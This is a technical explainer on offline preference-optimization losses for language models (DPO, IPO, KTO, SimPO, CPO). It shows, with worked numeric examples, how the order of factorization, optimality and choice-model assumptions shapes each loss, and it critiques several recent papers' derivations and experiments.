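# How the order of modeling assumptions changes preference optimization losses

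## The three assumptions in a preference loss

An offline preference loss is a formula for training a language model on human judgments collected beforehand. Usually a person reads two responses to the same question and marks the better one, but some data sets contain single responses marked good or bad. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, and it is called "offline" because the model generates no new text during the process. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed the best-known loss of this kind, DPO, in *Direct Preference Optimization*. IPO, KTO and SimPO followed by 2024. According to Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, developers have used DPO or one of its variants to train models including Llama 3 Instruct, Nemotron 4 340B and Tülu 3.

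These losses are a simpler alternative to an older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF first fits a reward model, a network that gives each response a numerical score, to the judgments. It then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses, which requires repeatedly sampling text from it. DPO has the same goal but uses a single formula. Deriving that formula from RLHF requires assumptions about how a response breaks into tokens, whether the policy in the formula is an exact optimum, and how people choose between responses. IPO, KTO and SimPO each drop or alter at least one of these assumptions.

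### Pairs, policies and rewards

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l (the letters stand for "win" and "lose"). In Rafailov and colleagues' procedure, both responses come from the model about to be trained, and human labelers pick the winner. Much current data is produced without labelers. Lambert reports that the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, both from 2025, took the chosen responses from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B. The "preference" in such pairs records which model wrote the text, so a theory of human choice can serve only as a tool for fitting the data.

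The policy is the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses, written π(y|x). A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a whole response is a product:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) · …

Taking the logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum. A three-token response whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5 has probability 0.2 and log-probability −1.61, or −0.54 per token on average. DPO uses four such sums for each preference pair: the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, each under the current policy and the reference policy.

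The reference policy, π_ref, is a fixed starting model that training is meant to stay close to. It is normally the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate good example responses. Closeness matters because a reward model is reliable only on text resembling what it learned from. The KL-regularized objective puts the wish for reward and the wish for closeness into one expression:

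maximize over π: E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(x, y) is the reward of response y, and E is the average over responses sampled from the policy π. The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence is the average, over those same responses, of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they diverge. β sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from π_ref.

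What remains is a link between rewards and judgments. The logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), turns any number into a probability: σ(0) is 0.5, σ(1) is 0.73, σ(2) is 0.88 and σ(−1) is 0.27. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, applies it to the reward difference, so that

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)).

Only the difference counts. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves every predicted choice as it was.

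### A prompt with two responses

Suppose that a prompt has exactly two possible responses, a and b, to which the reference policy gives probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. People's judgments follow the Bradley-Terry model with a reward gap of 1 in favor of a, and β = 1. People then prefer a with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.73, although the reference policy produces b more often.

The objective trades expected reward against a KL penalty. If a has a reward of 1 and b has a reward of 0, leaving the policy at the reference scores 0.2. Raising the probability of a to 0.4 gives an expected reward of 0.4 and a KL penalty of 0.105, for a total of 0.295. At 0.5, the penalty is 0.223 and the total falls to 0.277. A policy that always answers a has an expected reward of 1 but a penalty of 1.61, for a total of -0.61. The best policy therefore answers a with a probability near 0.4, so it still produces b more often,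 although nearly three quarters of the judges prefer a.

### Factorization, optimality and choice

Factorization means writing the probability or score of a whole response as a product or sum over smaller parts. This is always possible for the probability when a model writes token by token, but for the score it is an assumption. Suppose a recipe is correct except for the oven temperature. We can give the whole recipe one score, or assume that its score is a sum of token rewards in which the wrong number is penalized. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) points out that the reinforcement learning in standard RLHF works on tokens, whereas the original derivation of DPO treats the whole response as one action with one reward. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) says that SimPO also starts from whole responses, and objects that a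 preference model defined on whole responses doesn't describe the quality of partial ones.

The optimality assumption is that the policy in a formula exactly maximizes the stated objective. People make a similar assumption when they infer how much a commuter values his time from the tolls he pays, which works only if he picked the best route for himself. In the two-response case, someone who observes a policy that assigns probability 0.5 to response a and assumes it is optimal will infer a reward gap of 1.39, because 0.5 would be optimal at that gap. The true gap is 1. DPO uses this kind of inference to turn a policy into a reward, then replaces the optimal policy with a trainable one that is not yet optimal.

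Optimal here means optimal for the KL-regularized objective, which does not guarantee agreement with the judges. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, regard this gap as a hidden flaw. They argue that the derivation of DPO requires, without stating it, that the optimal policy give the preferred response the higher probability. This happens only if log[π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] exceeds −(reward gap)/β. The two-response case fails this condition because log(0.2/0.8) is −1.39, which is below −1. A theorem about contradictory preferences in *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) has the same inequality in other notation. It also implies that the DPO optimum favors b (0.73 × 0.2 = 0.146 against 0.27 × 0.8 = 0.216).

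The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show that DPO and RLHF differ. DPO's formula depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference. The odds of a against b rise from 0.25 under the reference to 0.68 under the optimum, a factor of e, whose logarithm equals the reward gap of 1. The link between policy and preference therefore holds. As Yang and colleagues note, two-stage RLHF arrives at the same policy, which still favors b. Their inequality is better read as showing the risk of combining a poor reference policy with a strong penalty for moving away from it.

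A choice model is a rule that turns the scores of responses into the probability of a human judgment. Bradley-Terry is one of many such rules. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) interprets it psychologically, as a judge who adds a random shock to the reward of each response and picks the response with the larger total. If the difference of the shocks follows the logistic distribution, the result is Bradley-Terry. If it follows a standard normal distribution, a reward gap of 1 yields a preference probability of 0.84 instead of Bradley-Terry's 0.73. The paper itself treats the function from reward gap to preference probability as unknown. *DPO Unchained* (2025) goes further and argues that a preference loss can be justified without any particular model of human choice, though its framework still includes a human choice function that the designer may vary.

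Besides fixing the shape of one curve, Bradley-Terry constrains how preferences between different pairs of responses relate. The log-odds of a preference with probability p is log[p/(1 − p)], which is 1 when p is 0.73. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that preferences fit the model exactly when the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of three responses (a over b, b over c, c over a). If people prefer a to b with probability 0.73 and b to c with probability 0.73, they must prefer a to c with log-odds of 2, or probability 0.88, for the model to hold. If that probability is also 0.73, Bradley-Terry is false even though the ranking a, b, c is consistent. With only two responses, the model can fit any probability strictly between 0 and 1, because some reward gap reproduces it.

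### What "order" can mean

If three assumptions jointly imply a loss, they imply the same loss in any order. Order therefore matters in preference optimization only when moving an assumption also changes what it covers, which happens in three ways.

One assumption concerns the set of policies over which the maximum is taken. The formula for the optimal policy behind DPO comes from maximizing over the tabular policy class, the idealized set of all possible response distributions. As Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) stress in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, a real network has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompt and response, so the optimal policy may be one that no setting of the weights can produce. Finding the best policy in the tabular class and then the nearest one the network can represent is a different procedure from finding the best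 policy among those the network can represent. The second procedure keeps the optimum within the network's reach, but the formula may no longer describe it. This problem is separate from having the wrong choice model. Wills and colleagues prove that more capacity in the scoring network can remove the error due to limited scores, but not the error due to a failure of Bradley-Terry.

Order also matters when an assumption about whole responses becomes one about tokens. Suppose two responses have two tokens each, with a reward gap of 0.5 at each position. *From r to Q* (Rafailov et al., 2024) sums the token rewards before applying Bradley-Terry, which gives a single preference probability of σ(1) = 0.73 and a logistic loss of 0.31. *TokenRatio* (2026) instead assumes a Bradley-Terry preference at every step. Each step then has a preference probability of σ(0.5) = 0.62, and a loss that sums over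 the two steps is 0.95. Moving to tokens does not always change the loss, since *From r to Q* still arrives at the DPO loss by keeping the sum inside the logistic function.

The last difference is what one fits to the data. Two-stage RLHF fits a reward model to the judgments and then optimizes a policy for that reward, while DPO fits the policy to the judgments directly. With the full split of 73 to 27 in the two-response case, the reward model learns a gap of 1, and solving the objective for that reward gives response a a probability of about 0.40. DPO adjusts that probability itself until its formula predicts 73 percent, and also reaches about 0.40. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that this agreement holds more generally, given exact optimization, a reward model and a policy that cover the same set of reward functions, and a network that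 can express the best policy. Outside those conditions, learning a reward first can change the result. Their preferred explanation is that a simple reward is often easier to learn from the data than the policy that maximizes it.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland et al., 2024) shows that DPO and two-stage RLHF have the same optimal policy even when people's preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry model, provided that a best-fitting Bradley-Terry reward exists. Both methods then make the same mistake because they share the same false assumption. Whether an assumption is true is therefore separate from where it enters the derivation, and a difference between two losses is not necessarily evidence that either describes people correctly.

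### Four losses compared

The same paper by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues introduced IPO, which works directly with preference probabilities and needs no Bradley-Terry reward. KTO replaces the comparison of two responses with a judgment of one. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) drops the reference policy and uses length normalization, scoring a response by its average log-probability per token. The step numbers in the table show where each assumption enters the derivation of the loss.

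| Loss | Factorization | Optimality | Choice model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | One score per whole response; token log-probabilities add up to it | Step 1: the policy exactly maximizes reward minus the KL penalty | Step 2: Bradley-Terry on the reward difference |
| IPO | As in DPO | Step 2: the policy exactly maximizes preference probability minus the KL penalty | No Bradley-Terry; in step 1 the average probability of winning a comparison takes the place of the reward |
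| KTO | As in DPO | Not needed to define the loss; offers one reason for step 1, scoring by the log ratio to the reference | Step 2: a logistic value for a single response, measured from a reference point |
| SimPO | Step 1: average log-probability per token, still one score per response | None, and no reference policy | Step 2: Bradley-Terry with a target margin |

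## DPO: solve for the optimal policy, then apply the choice model

The DPO derivation starts from the KL-regularized objective and doesn't use human judgments until its third line. Before that, r can be any reward function, even one unrelated to what people prefer. Rafailov and colleagues give the algebra in an appendix. It is short enough to check by hand on the prompt with two responses, where the reference policy gives a and b probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β = 1.

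### From the objective to the loss

The first line solves the objective. For one prompt, the quantity to maximize is the average, over responses drawn from π, of r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. Dividing by −β turns this into a minimization, and moving the reward inside the logarithm leaves the average of log[π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β))]. The denominator is a reweighted reference policy whose values do not add up to one. Their sum is the partition function,

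Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β),

and dividing by it gives a proper distribution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The expression to minimize is now KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are equal, so π* is the unique optimum. In the example, Z is 0.2e + 0.8 = 1.344, and the optimal probability of a is 0.544/1.344 = 0.405.

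This line uses two assumptions: the tabular policy class and a factorization that gives each whole response a single reward.

The second line takes logarithms and solves for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

This step depends on the optimality assumption, because the equation holds only for the policy that is exactly optimal for r. For response a, the two terms are 0.705 and 0.295, which add up to the true reward of 1. For b, they are −0.295 and 0.295, which add up to 0.

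The third line brings in the choice model. Substituting the reward of each response into Bradley-Terry puts β log Z(x) on both sides of a subtraction, where it cancels:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] − β log[π*(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x)]).

In the example this is σ(0.705 + 0.295) = σ(1) = 0.73, as it should be. Without the cancellation, the formula would be unusable for language models, because Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10^500 responses of length 100 alone. Z(x) cancels because both responses answer the same prompt and Bradley-Terry depends only on the difference between their rewards. Rafailov and colleagues show that it also cancels in the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings of several responses.

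The last line replaces the unknown π* with the policy in training, π_θ, and fits it to the judgments by maximum likelihood:

L_DPO = −E[ log σ(β log[π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]) ].

This step is legitimate even though π_θ is not the optimum for the true reward, because any policy that gives every response a positive probability is the exact optimum for its own implicit reward, β log[π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. For that reward, Z(x) is the sum of π_θ over all responses, which is 1. Training therefore searches through reward functions, each written as its optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every reward function has this form once a suitable constant is added for each prompt, and these constants change neither the predicted choices nor the optimal policy. In a tabular class, the optimality assumption thus amounts to a change of variables. The last line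 still assumes that the judgments follow Bradley-Terry and that the network can reach the policy they imply.

In a gradient step, each judgment pushes up the log-probability of the winner and pushes down that of the loser, with weight β(1 − q), where q is the probability that the formula currently assigns to that judgment. At the start, π_θ equals π_ref, so q is 0.5 for every pair. If 73 percent of judges choose a and 27 percent choose b, the upward and downward pushes on a's log-probability cancel when the formula's probability that a wins is 0.73. This happens when the policy's probability of a is 0.405.

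### Two-stage RLHF reverses the order

Two-stage RLHF applies the choice model first. The reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that outputs one number, and training minimizes −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the judgments. The learned reward then goes into the KL-regularized objective. Because text consists of discrete tokens, developers cannot differentiate this objective directly, so they normally use a reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization).

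Both orders lead to the same policy if the class is tabular, coverage is full, and the preference probabilities are exact and strictly between 0 and 1. In either method, the loss is smallest when the predicted preference probability for every compared pair equals the true one. For the reward model, the difference between the learned rewards in each pair then equals the log-odds of the preference. If the comparisons link all responses, directly or through a chain, the learned reward equals the true reward plus a constant for the prompt, and solving the objective gives π*. For DPO, the difference between the implicit rewards must equal the same log-odds. The ratio π_θ/π_ref is then proportional to exp(r/β), and because probabilities add up to one, π_θ must also be π*. Both procedures therefore end at 0.405 in the example.

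When the preference data doesn't cover a response, the DPO loss doesn't determine that response's probability. Suppose there is a third response c that no judge saw, and the reference probabilities of a, b and c are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The DPO loss fixes only the ratio of a to b, at 0.68, so a policy with probabilities 0.2, 0.294 and 0.506 has the same loss as one with 0.02, 0.029 and 0.951. A reward model is also trained without data on c, but once it assigns c a score, the KL penalty in the second stage determines how much probability c receives.

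The agreement also holds only at the optimum, which training may not reach. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. DPO achieved a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than PPO, even when PPO received the classifier's scores directly. Since that version of PPO used the true reward, its worse result must have come from the optimization. The agreement also fails if the network cannot represent π* or if the labels are one-sided.

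### Another penalty in the first line

The KL divergence is an f-divergence. Each f-divergence has a generating function f with f(1) = 0, and equals the average of f(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses from the reference policy. The penalty in RLHF, known as reverse KL, has f(u) = u log u. In *Beyond Reverse KL*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) examined how DPO changes when the first line uses a different f.

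At an optimum where every response has positive probability, moving a little probability from one response to another brings no gain. So r(x, y) − β f′(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) must have the same value for all responses to a prompt, where f′ is the derivative of f. That common value takes over the role of β log Z(x) and cancels in Bradley-Terry in the same way. The resulting loss is

−log σ(β f′(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β f′(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))).

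The choice model stays as it was, while the formula for the implicit reward changes. The optimum changes too, as the two-response example shows with the same judges and β = 1 throughout:

| Penalty | f′(u) | Gives a DPO-type loss | Optimal probability of a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | log u + 1 | Yes | 0.405 |
| Forward KL | −1/u | Yes | 0.447 |
| Jensen-Shannon | log[2u/(1 + u)] | Yes | 0.682 |
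| Chi-squared | 2(u − 1) | No | 0.280 |

The last column shows that the same preferences can produce an optimum above or below one half, depending on the penalty. It doesn't rank the penalties by merit, because they have different natural scales.

Chi-squared fails because its derivative at zero is finite, so the optimal policy can give a response zero probability. With β = 0.1 and a reward gap of 2, the optimal policy under chi-squared never produces b. The formula then gives a reward gap of 1 and predicts that 73 percent of judges prefer a, when the true figure is 88 percent. Wang and colleagues avoided such cases by requiring a convex f whose derivative is invertible and undefined at zero. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) showed in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* that, for a smooth f whose derivative has a limit at zero, the DPO-type loss follows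 if and only if that limit is minus infinity. f need not be convex, because the derivation only computes a reward from a policy and never the reverse.

In 2023, Wang and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's dialogue preferences and found that the penalties that produced more varied text also gave lower accuracy on the preferences. Switching from reverse KL to forward KL raised the share of distinct word pairs in the generated text from 0.151 to 0.210 but lowered accuracy from 67.2 to 54.3 percent. Jensen-Shannon was close to reverse KL on both measures, with a share of 0.159 and an accuracy of 66.8 percent.

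Pipano and colleagues also prove that different objectives can lead to the same loss. If the first line penalizes divergence only on responses that occur in the data, the optimum of this weaker objective satisfies the same equation, so the derivation ends in the same loss. But if some response outside the data has at least as high a reward as those inside it, the weaker objective's optimum multiplies the probability of every response in the data by at most c, the point where f is smallest. For reverse KL, c is 1/e, so the preferred and rejected responses both lose at least 63 percent of their probability. That probability moves to responses outside the data, which is the coverage problem again.

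Pipano and colleagues propose using an f with its minimum at 1 or above, a condition they prove necessary but not sufficient for avoiding the loss of probability. Their example is SquaredPO, which uses f(u) = (log u)²/2. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarize Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare the results with the original model's summaries. DPO won 51.8 percent of comparisons after one epoch (one pass through the data), 45.0 percent after two and 34.7 percent after four. SquaredPO won 50.8, 50.6 and 51.0 percent. SquaredPO prevented the decline but barely improved on the original model. It was trained with standard DPO settings, which had not been tuned for it.

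### Does the optimum have to favor the preferred response?

The inequality that the two-response case fails is the condition in a theorem from Yang and colleagues' May 2026 ICML paper. The theorem states that DPO and RLHF optimize equivalent objectives if and only if δ_ref > −(reward gap)/β for every pair in the data, where δ is the log-odds that a policy gives to the preferred response over the rejected one, log[π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x)].

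When the inequality fails, they warn of an "undesirable solution space" that contains every policy with δ_ref < δ < 0. Such a policy has moved toward the preferred response but still gives it the lower probability. In the example, these are the policies that choose a with probability between 0.2 and 0.5. The DPO loss can decrease in this region while its gradient weakens, so they argue that training may get stuck there.

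But the RLHF optimum is also in that region. It has δ = δ_ref + (reward gap)/β, which is above δ_ref because the gap is positive, and below zero whenever the inequality fails strictly. A DPO run that ends at 0.405 therefore gives the result RLHF prescribes.

The algebra of the derivation does not depend on the sign of δ either, as the example showed. Yang and colleagues concede this in their appendix and base the theorem on a different argument. They write that the DPO loss for a pair always falls as δ rises, so DPO's optimum lies at infinity while RLHF's is finite. In their proof, they start from the RLHF optimum and raise δ by 2ε for a single pair, which lowers the loss on that pair from −log σ(gap) to −log σ(gap + 2βε). They conclude that the RLHF optimum does not minimize the DPO loss.

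This calculation includes judges who chose a but omits those who chose b. Raising δ by 1 in the example lowers the loss on an a-over-b judgment from 0.313 to 0.127, but raises the loss on a b-over-a judgment from 1.313 to 2.127. Under Bradley-Terry with a gap of 1, judges choose b 27 percent of the time, so the average loss rises from 0.582 to 0.665. When the data contains both kinds of judgment, the RLHF optimum does minimize the DPO loss, so the proof works only for one-sided labels.

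The argument also never uses its assumption that the inequality fails. Take a reference policy that gives a and b probabilities of 0.5 each, which easily satisfies the inequality. The RLHF optimum is now 0.73, the margin in the DPO loss is still 1, and raising δ by 1 still lowers the one-sided loss from 0.313 to 0.127. If the argument were sound, it would also refute the equivalence for reference policies that satisfy the inequality, which would contradict the other half of the theorem.

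Elsewhere in the appendices, Yang and colleagues work with exact preference probabilities. To prove a guarantee for their own loss, they write DPO's optimum as δ_ref + (reward gap)/β, which is finite and identical to RLHF's. Another theorem relies on the fact that the loss is smallest when predicted and true preference probabilities agree. For DPO, this gives the RLHF optimum whenever the reference policy has full support.

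Neither case supports the "if and only if". With exact probabilities and a tabular class, DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy, which may still make the rejected response more likely. With one-sided labels, DPO departs from RLHF whatever the reference policy is, and unrestricted optimization increases the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one without limit. The condition on the reference policy determines only whether the RLHF optimum ranks the two responses as the judges do.

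That question concerns relative versus absolute preference. DPO and RLHF guarantee only that the preferred response has better odds than under the reference policy, and it isn't obvious that it should also end up more probable than the rejected one. If tokens have an average log-probability of −0.5, a 300-token answer has a log-probability 50 below that of a 200-token answer, regardless of quality. Yang and colleagues found that 45.5 percent of pairs violated their condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β = 0.1. The standard deviation of δ_ref across pairs was 46.7, which length differences alone could produce, while the reward term averaged only 0.20. The violation rate therefore measures little more than how often the reference policy gives the preferred response the lower probability.

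Their point about weak gradients still holds for training. The weight on an a-over-b judgment starts at 0.5, whatever the reference policy, and has fallen to σ(βδ_ref) by the time δ reaches zero. For a pair with δ_ref = −46.7 and β = 0.1, that is about 0.009. A finite training run will often stop before δ changes sign for such a pair.

### Constrained Preference Optimization

Yang and colleagues want a loss that does secure the absolute preference. Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO) adds a bonus of γ times the average δ over the data to the KL-regularized objective, and then follows DPO's order: characterize the optimum, solve for the reward, substitute into Bradley-Terry. The bonus leaves terms in 1/π* behind, which nobody can compute before training, so they put the reference policy in its place. The loss becomes

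−log σ(β(δ_θ − δ_ref) − γ[1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x)]).

The subtracted term is a margin that the policy must exceed. In the two-response example, the bracket equals 6.25, so with exact preference probabilities, any γ above 0.062 puts the minimum of the loss where response *a* has probability greater than one half.

The objective in the first step of this derivation has no maximum. Its bonus contains −γ log π(y_l|x), which grows without bound as the probability of the rejected response approaches zero, while the reward and the KL penalty stay finite. In the example with γ = 0.1, the policy that gives a and b equal probability scores 0.28. Lowering the probability of b to 10⁻¹⁰ raises the score to 1.69, and lowering it to 10⁻²⁰ raises it to 4.0. The objective DPO starts from does have a maximum, but here the "optimal policy" that enters Bradley-Terry is only locally optimal at best.

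The size of the margin is also puzzling in practice. A response with a log-probability of −50 under the reference policy has a 1/π_ref of about 5 × 10²¹. Even multiplied by the γ of 0.25 that Yang and colleagues used, this would be far larger than every other term and would give all pairs the same gradient weight. But their results vary with γ, which suggests that the code rescales these probabilities, although the paper's algorithm includes no such step.

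Yang and colleagues also derive a stricter version, E-CPOC, which requires δ to exceed a fixed margin γ for every pair. Its correction stays a reasonable size because it depends on δ_ref rather than 1/π_ref. When δ_ref is far below γ, the correction cancels the reference policy almost entirely and leaves an ordinary margin loss, −log σ(β(δ_θ − γ)). They report no experiments with E-CPOC.

For CPO they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a version of UltraFeedback, a widely used preference data set, and tested it on two benchmarks in which a language model judges the answers. AlpacaEval 2 has a win rate corrected for answer length:

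| Loss | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | 26.6% | 32.6% |
| SimPO | 25.9% | 30.0% |
| DPO | 25.1% | 28.9% |

On Arena-Hard, the 90 percent intervals of CPO and SimPO overlap, while those of CPO and DPO narrowly do not. The γ of 0.25 was also the best value in a sweep on AlpacaEval 2 itself. That sweep used a newer judge, and its length-controlled win rates ranged from 26.3 to 34.0 percent.

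The differences were much larger when the team deliberately spoiled the reference policy by fine-tuning the model on the rejected responses from 20, 30 or 40 percent of the data. They used the rest for preference training. DPO then reached length-controlled win rates of 17.2, 15.5 and 16.0 percent, and CPO reached 27.6, 27.4 and 24.3 percent. This is good evidence that a margin helps when the starting model is bad. The results are not evidence that DPO had departed from RLHF, because the team did not train a two-stage RLHF model from the same spoiled references, and that model's KL penalty would also have kept it close to them.

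Another comparison suggests that the violated condition is not the main reason for CPO's gains. Yang and colleagues ran DPO with every negative δ_ref set to zero, which removes the negative targets without changing the rest of the loss. This version scored 23.9 percent on AlpacaEval 2, while CPO scored 34.0 percent under the same judge.

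## Limiting the policy class before or after the optimum is solved

The DPO derivation first finds the optimum over all possible policies (the tabular class) and then restricts the policy to those the network can represent, while the second stage of RLHF optimizes only over policies the network can represent. If the network can't represent every policy, the two methods can therefore reach different policies, even with unlimited data and perfect optimization.

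Limiting the policy class before solving for the optimum can give a different policy from limiting it afterward, as an example with two prompts shows. Each prompt has two responses, 1 and 2, to which the reference policy gives equal probability, and β = 1. On the first prompt, 90 percent of judges prefer response 1. On the second, the judges are evenly split. The best tabular policy therefore picks response 1 with probability 0.9 on the first prompt and 0.5 on the second. Now suppose that the network cannot distinguish the prompts, so it must pick response 1 with the same probability p on both. DPO, trained on equal amounts of data from each prompt, gives p = 0.70, the average of 0.9 and 0.5. RLHF with the true reward gives p = 0.75, whose log-odds are the average of the log-odds of 0.9 and 0.5.

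Under the KL-regularized objective, 0.75 is the better answer, because RLHF maximizes that objective over every available p. In the DPO derivation, the objective equals a constant minus β · KL(π ‖ π*), where π* is the tabular optimum. Restricting the policy class and then maximizing therefore gives the same policy as finding π* and then choosing the available policy with the smallest KL(π ‖ π*). DPO's answer differs because DPO measures closeness to π* in another way.

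### Forward and backward KL

Hu, He and Wipf (2024) show in Theorem 3 of *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* that when training is confined to a set of policies S, the policy in S with the lowest RLHF loss under the true reward can differ from the policy in S with the lowest DPO loss. S may reflect the size of the network, but also weight decay, dropout or a limited number of training steps.

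The proof uses the setting of the two prompts above, with two equally likely responses per prompt, β = 1, and preference probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. Here the optimal policy π* picks each response as often as judges prefer it. Up to constants, the RLHF loss becomes the backward KL, KL(π_θ ‖ π*), and the DPO loss becomes the forward KL, KL(π* ‖ π_θ). Both divergences are zero when π_θ equals π*, so the methods agree when nothing constrains the policy.

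Away from that point, the two divergences penalize different errors. Backward KL averages over the trained policy's responses, so it heavily penalizes a policy that often gives responses π* rarely gives. Forward KL averages over the responses of π*, so it heavily penalizes a policy that gives some of them too little probability. In the example, π* gives response 2 to the first prompt only 10 percent of the time, while a policy with p = 0.70 gives it 30 percent of the time. Backward KL penalizes this excess more than forward KL does, which raises the RLHF solution to p = 0.75.

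The theorem shows only that the two minimizers can differ, and its proof ends with the two divergences, without giving a constraint that separates the minimizers. The shared probability p is one such constraint, but other constraints leave the minimizers equal. Suppose there is a single prompt with two responses, π* favors one of them with probability 0.9, and the network cannot assign it more than 0.8. Both losses decrease as that probability rises to 0.8, so both methods stop there. A restriction of this kind can make the minimizers differ when it forces a compromise between several targets.

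### The weight-decay test

Hu and colleagues tested this effect in training with three responses. The reference policy gave them probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the preferences were consistent with the proportions 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The trained policy had a free parameter for each response, so it could express any distribution over them. They trained one copy on the RLHF loss with the true reward and another on the DPO loss, with β = 0.1. To both losses they added the same penalty, α times a squared norm, as a stand-in for weight decay, a common way to keep parameters small. The two policies were practically identical at α = 0, and the distance between them grew considerably as α increased.

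An example with two responses shows how much the methods can differ. Suppose the reference policy is uniform, two thirds of judges prefer response a, and β = 0.1. Without a penalty, the probability of response a is 0.999 under both methods. With a penalty of 0.01 times the squared log-odds of the policy, it is 0.90 under RLHF and 0.68 under DPO.

Part of this drift arises because the two losses have the same minimum but differ in steepness around it, so the same penalty moves their policies away from it by different amounts. Reducing DPO's penalty to about a quarter of its value brings its policy back to 0.90. Such a correction always exists when there is only one log-odds to adjust, but with many prompts, a single penalty weight usually can't correct the policy on all of them. The test therefore confirms that a common training technique breaks the equivalence, though the distances in the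 test depend on using the same α for both losses.

### DPO without rewards or judges

If every real training run has constraints, the derivation of DPO from RLHF does not strictly describe any of them. Kong, Hu and colleagues (2025) draw this conclusion in *Common Learning Constraints Alter Interpretations of Direct Preference Optimization*. They rederive DPO from a simple Gaussian estimation problem, in a way that stays valid under constraints. An appendix by Hu and colleagues gives such a derivation in a few lines.

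For a judged pair, let R_θ stand for [π_θ(y_l|x)/π_θ(y_w|x)]^β, and let R_ref be the same quantity for the reference policy. Each is large when the policy in question favors the rejected response. The DPO loss for the pair can then be written as

log(R_θ + R_ref) − log R_ref,

where the last term does not depend on the weights. Now treat the square roots of R_θ and R_ref as two draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and an unknown variance v, which may differ from pair to pair. Up to a constant, their negative log-likelihood is log v + (R_θ + R_ref)/(2v). The best value of v is (R_θ + R_ref)/2, and substituting it leaves log(R_θ + R_ref) plus a constant. Minimizing this over the weights is the same as minimizing the DPO loss, although the argument mentions no reward, no choice model and no optimal policy.

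The Gaussian derivation is not a realistic description of preferences. The square root of a probability ratio is always positive, so it cannot come from a normal distribution centered on zero, and the only reason to choose that exponent is that it leads to DPO. Hu and colleagues, who do not believe that preferences are Gaussian, offer the derivation as evidence that a loss should be judged by how it behaves in training. It does show that good results with DPO do not confirm Bradley-Terry or the optimality assumption, since the same formula follows from false premises. But the derivation from RLHF is more informative because, unlike the Gaussian one, it predicts where training ends in the ideal case, for instance at a probability of 0.405 in the example with two responses.

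The loss on a pair rises with R_θ at the rate 1/(R_θ + R_ref). If R_ref is 4, meaning that the reference policy favored the rejected response, this rate halves as R_θ goes from 0 to 4. If R_ref is 0.25, it falls by a factor of 17 over the same range. R_ref therefore influences which pairs a constrained network leaves unsatisfied when it cannot satisfy them all. Kong and colleagues connect this behavior with compressive sensing, which reconstructs signals from few measurements using penalties of a similar shape, adjusted to the noise level.

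### DPO as a projection

Forward KL describes what DPO does in a special case. Gopalan and colleagues give a general description for judgments that follow Bradley-Terry. Every policy has an implicit reward, so a restricted policy class can express only a restricted set of rewards. DPO picks the reward r in that set that minimizes

Σ n(y, y′) · KL(P*(y preferred to y′) ‖ P_r(y preferred to y′)),

where the sum runs over all compared pairs, n is the number of times the data compares that pair, P* is the true preference probability and P_r is the one that r predicts. This is a projection of the true reward onto the rewards that the class can express. If the true reward is among them, every term can be zero and the counts are irrelevant. Otherwise the counts decide which errors DPO accepts.

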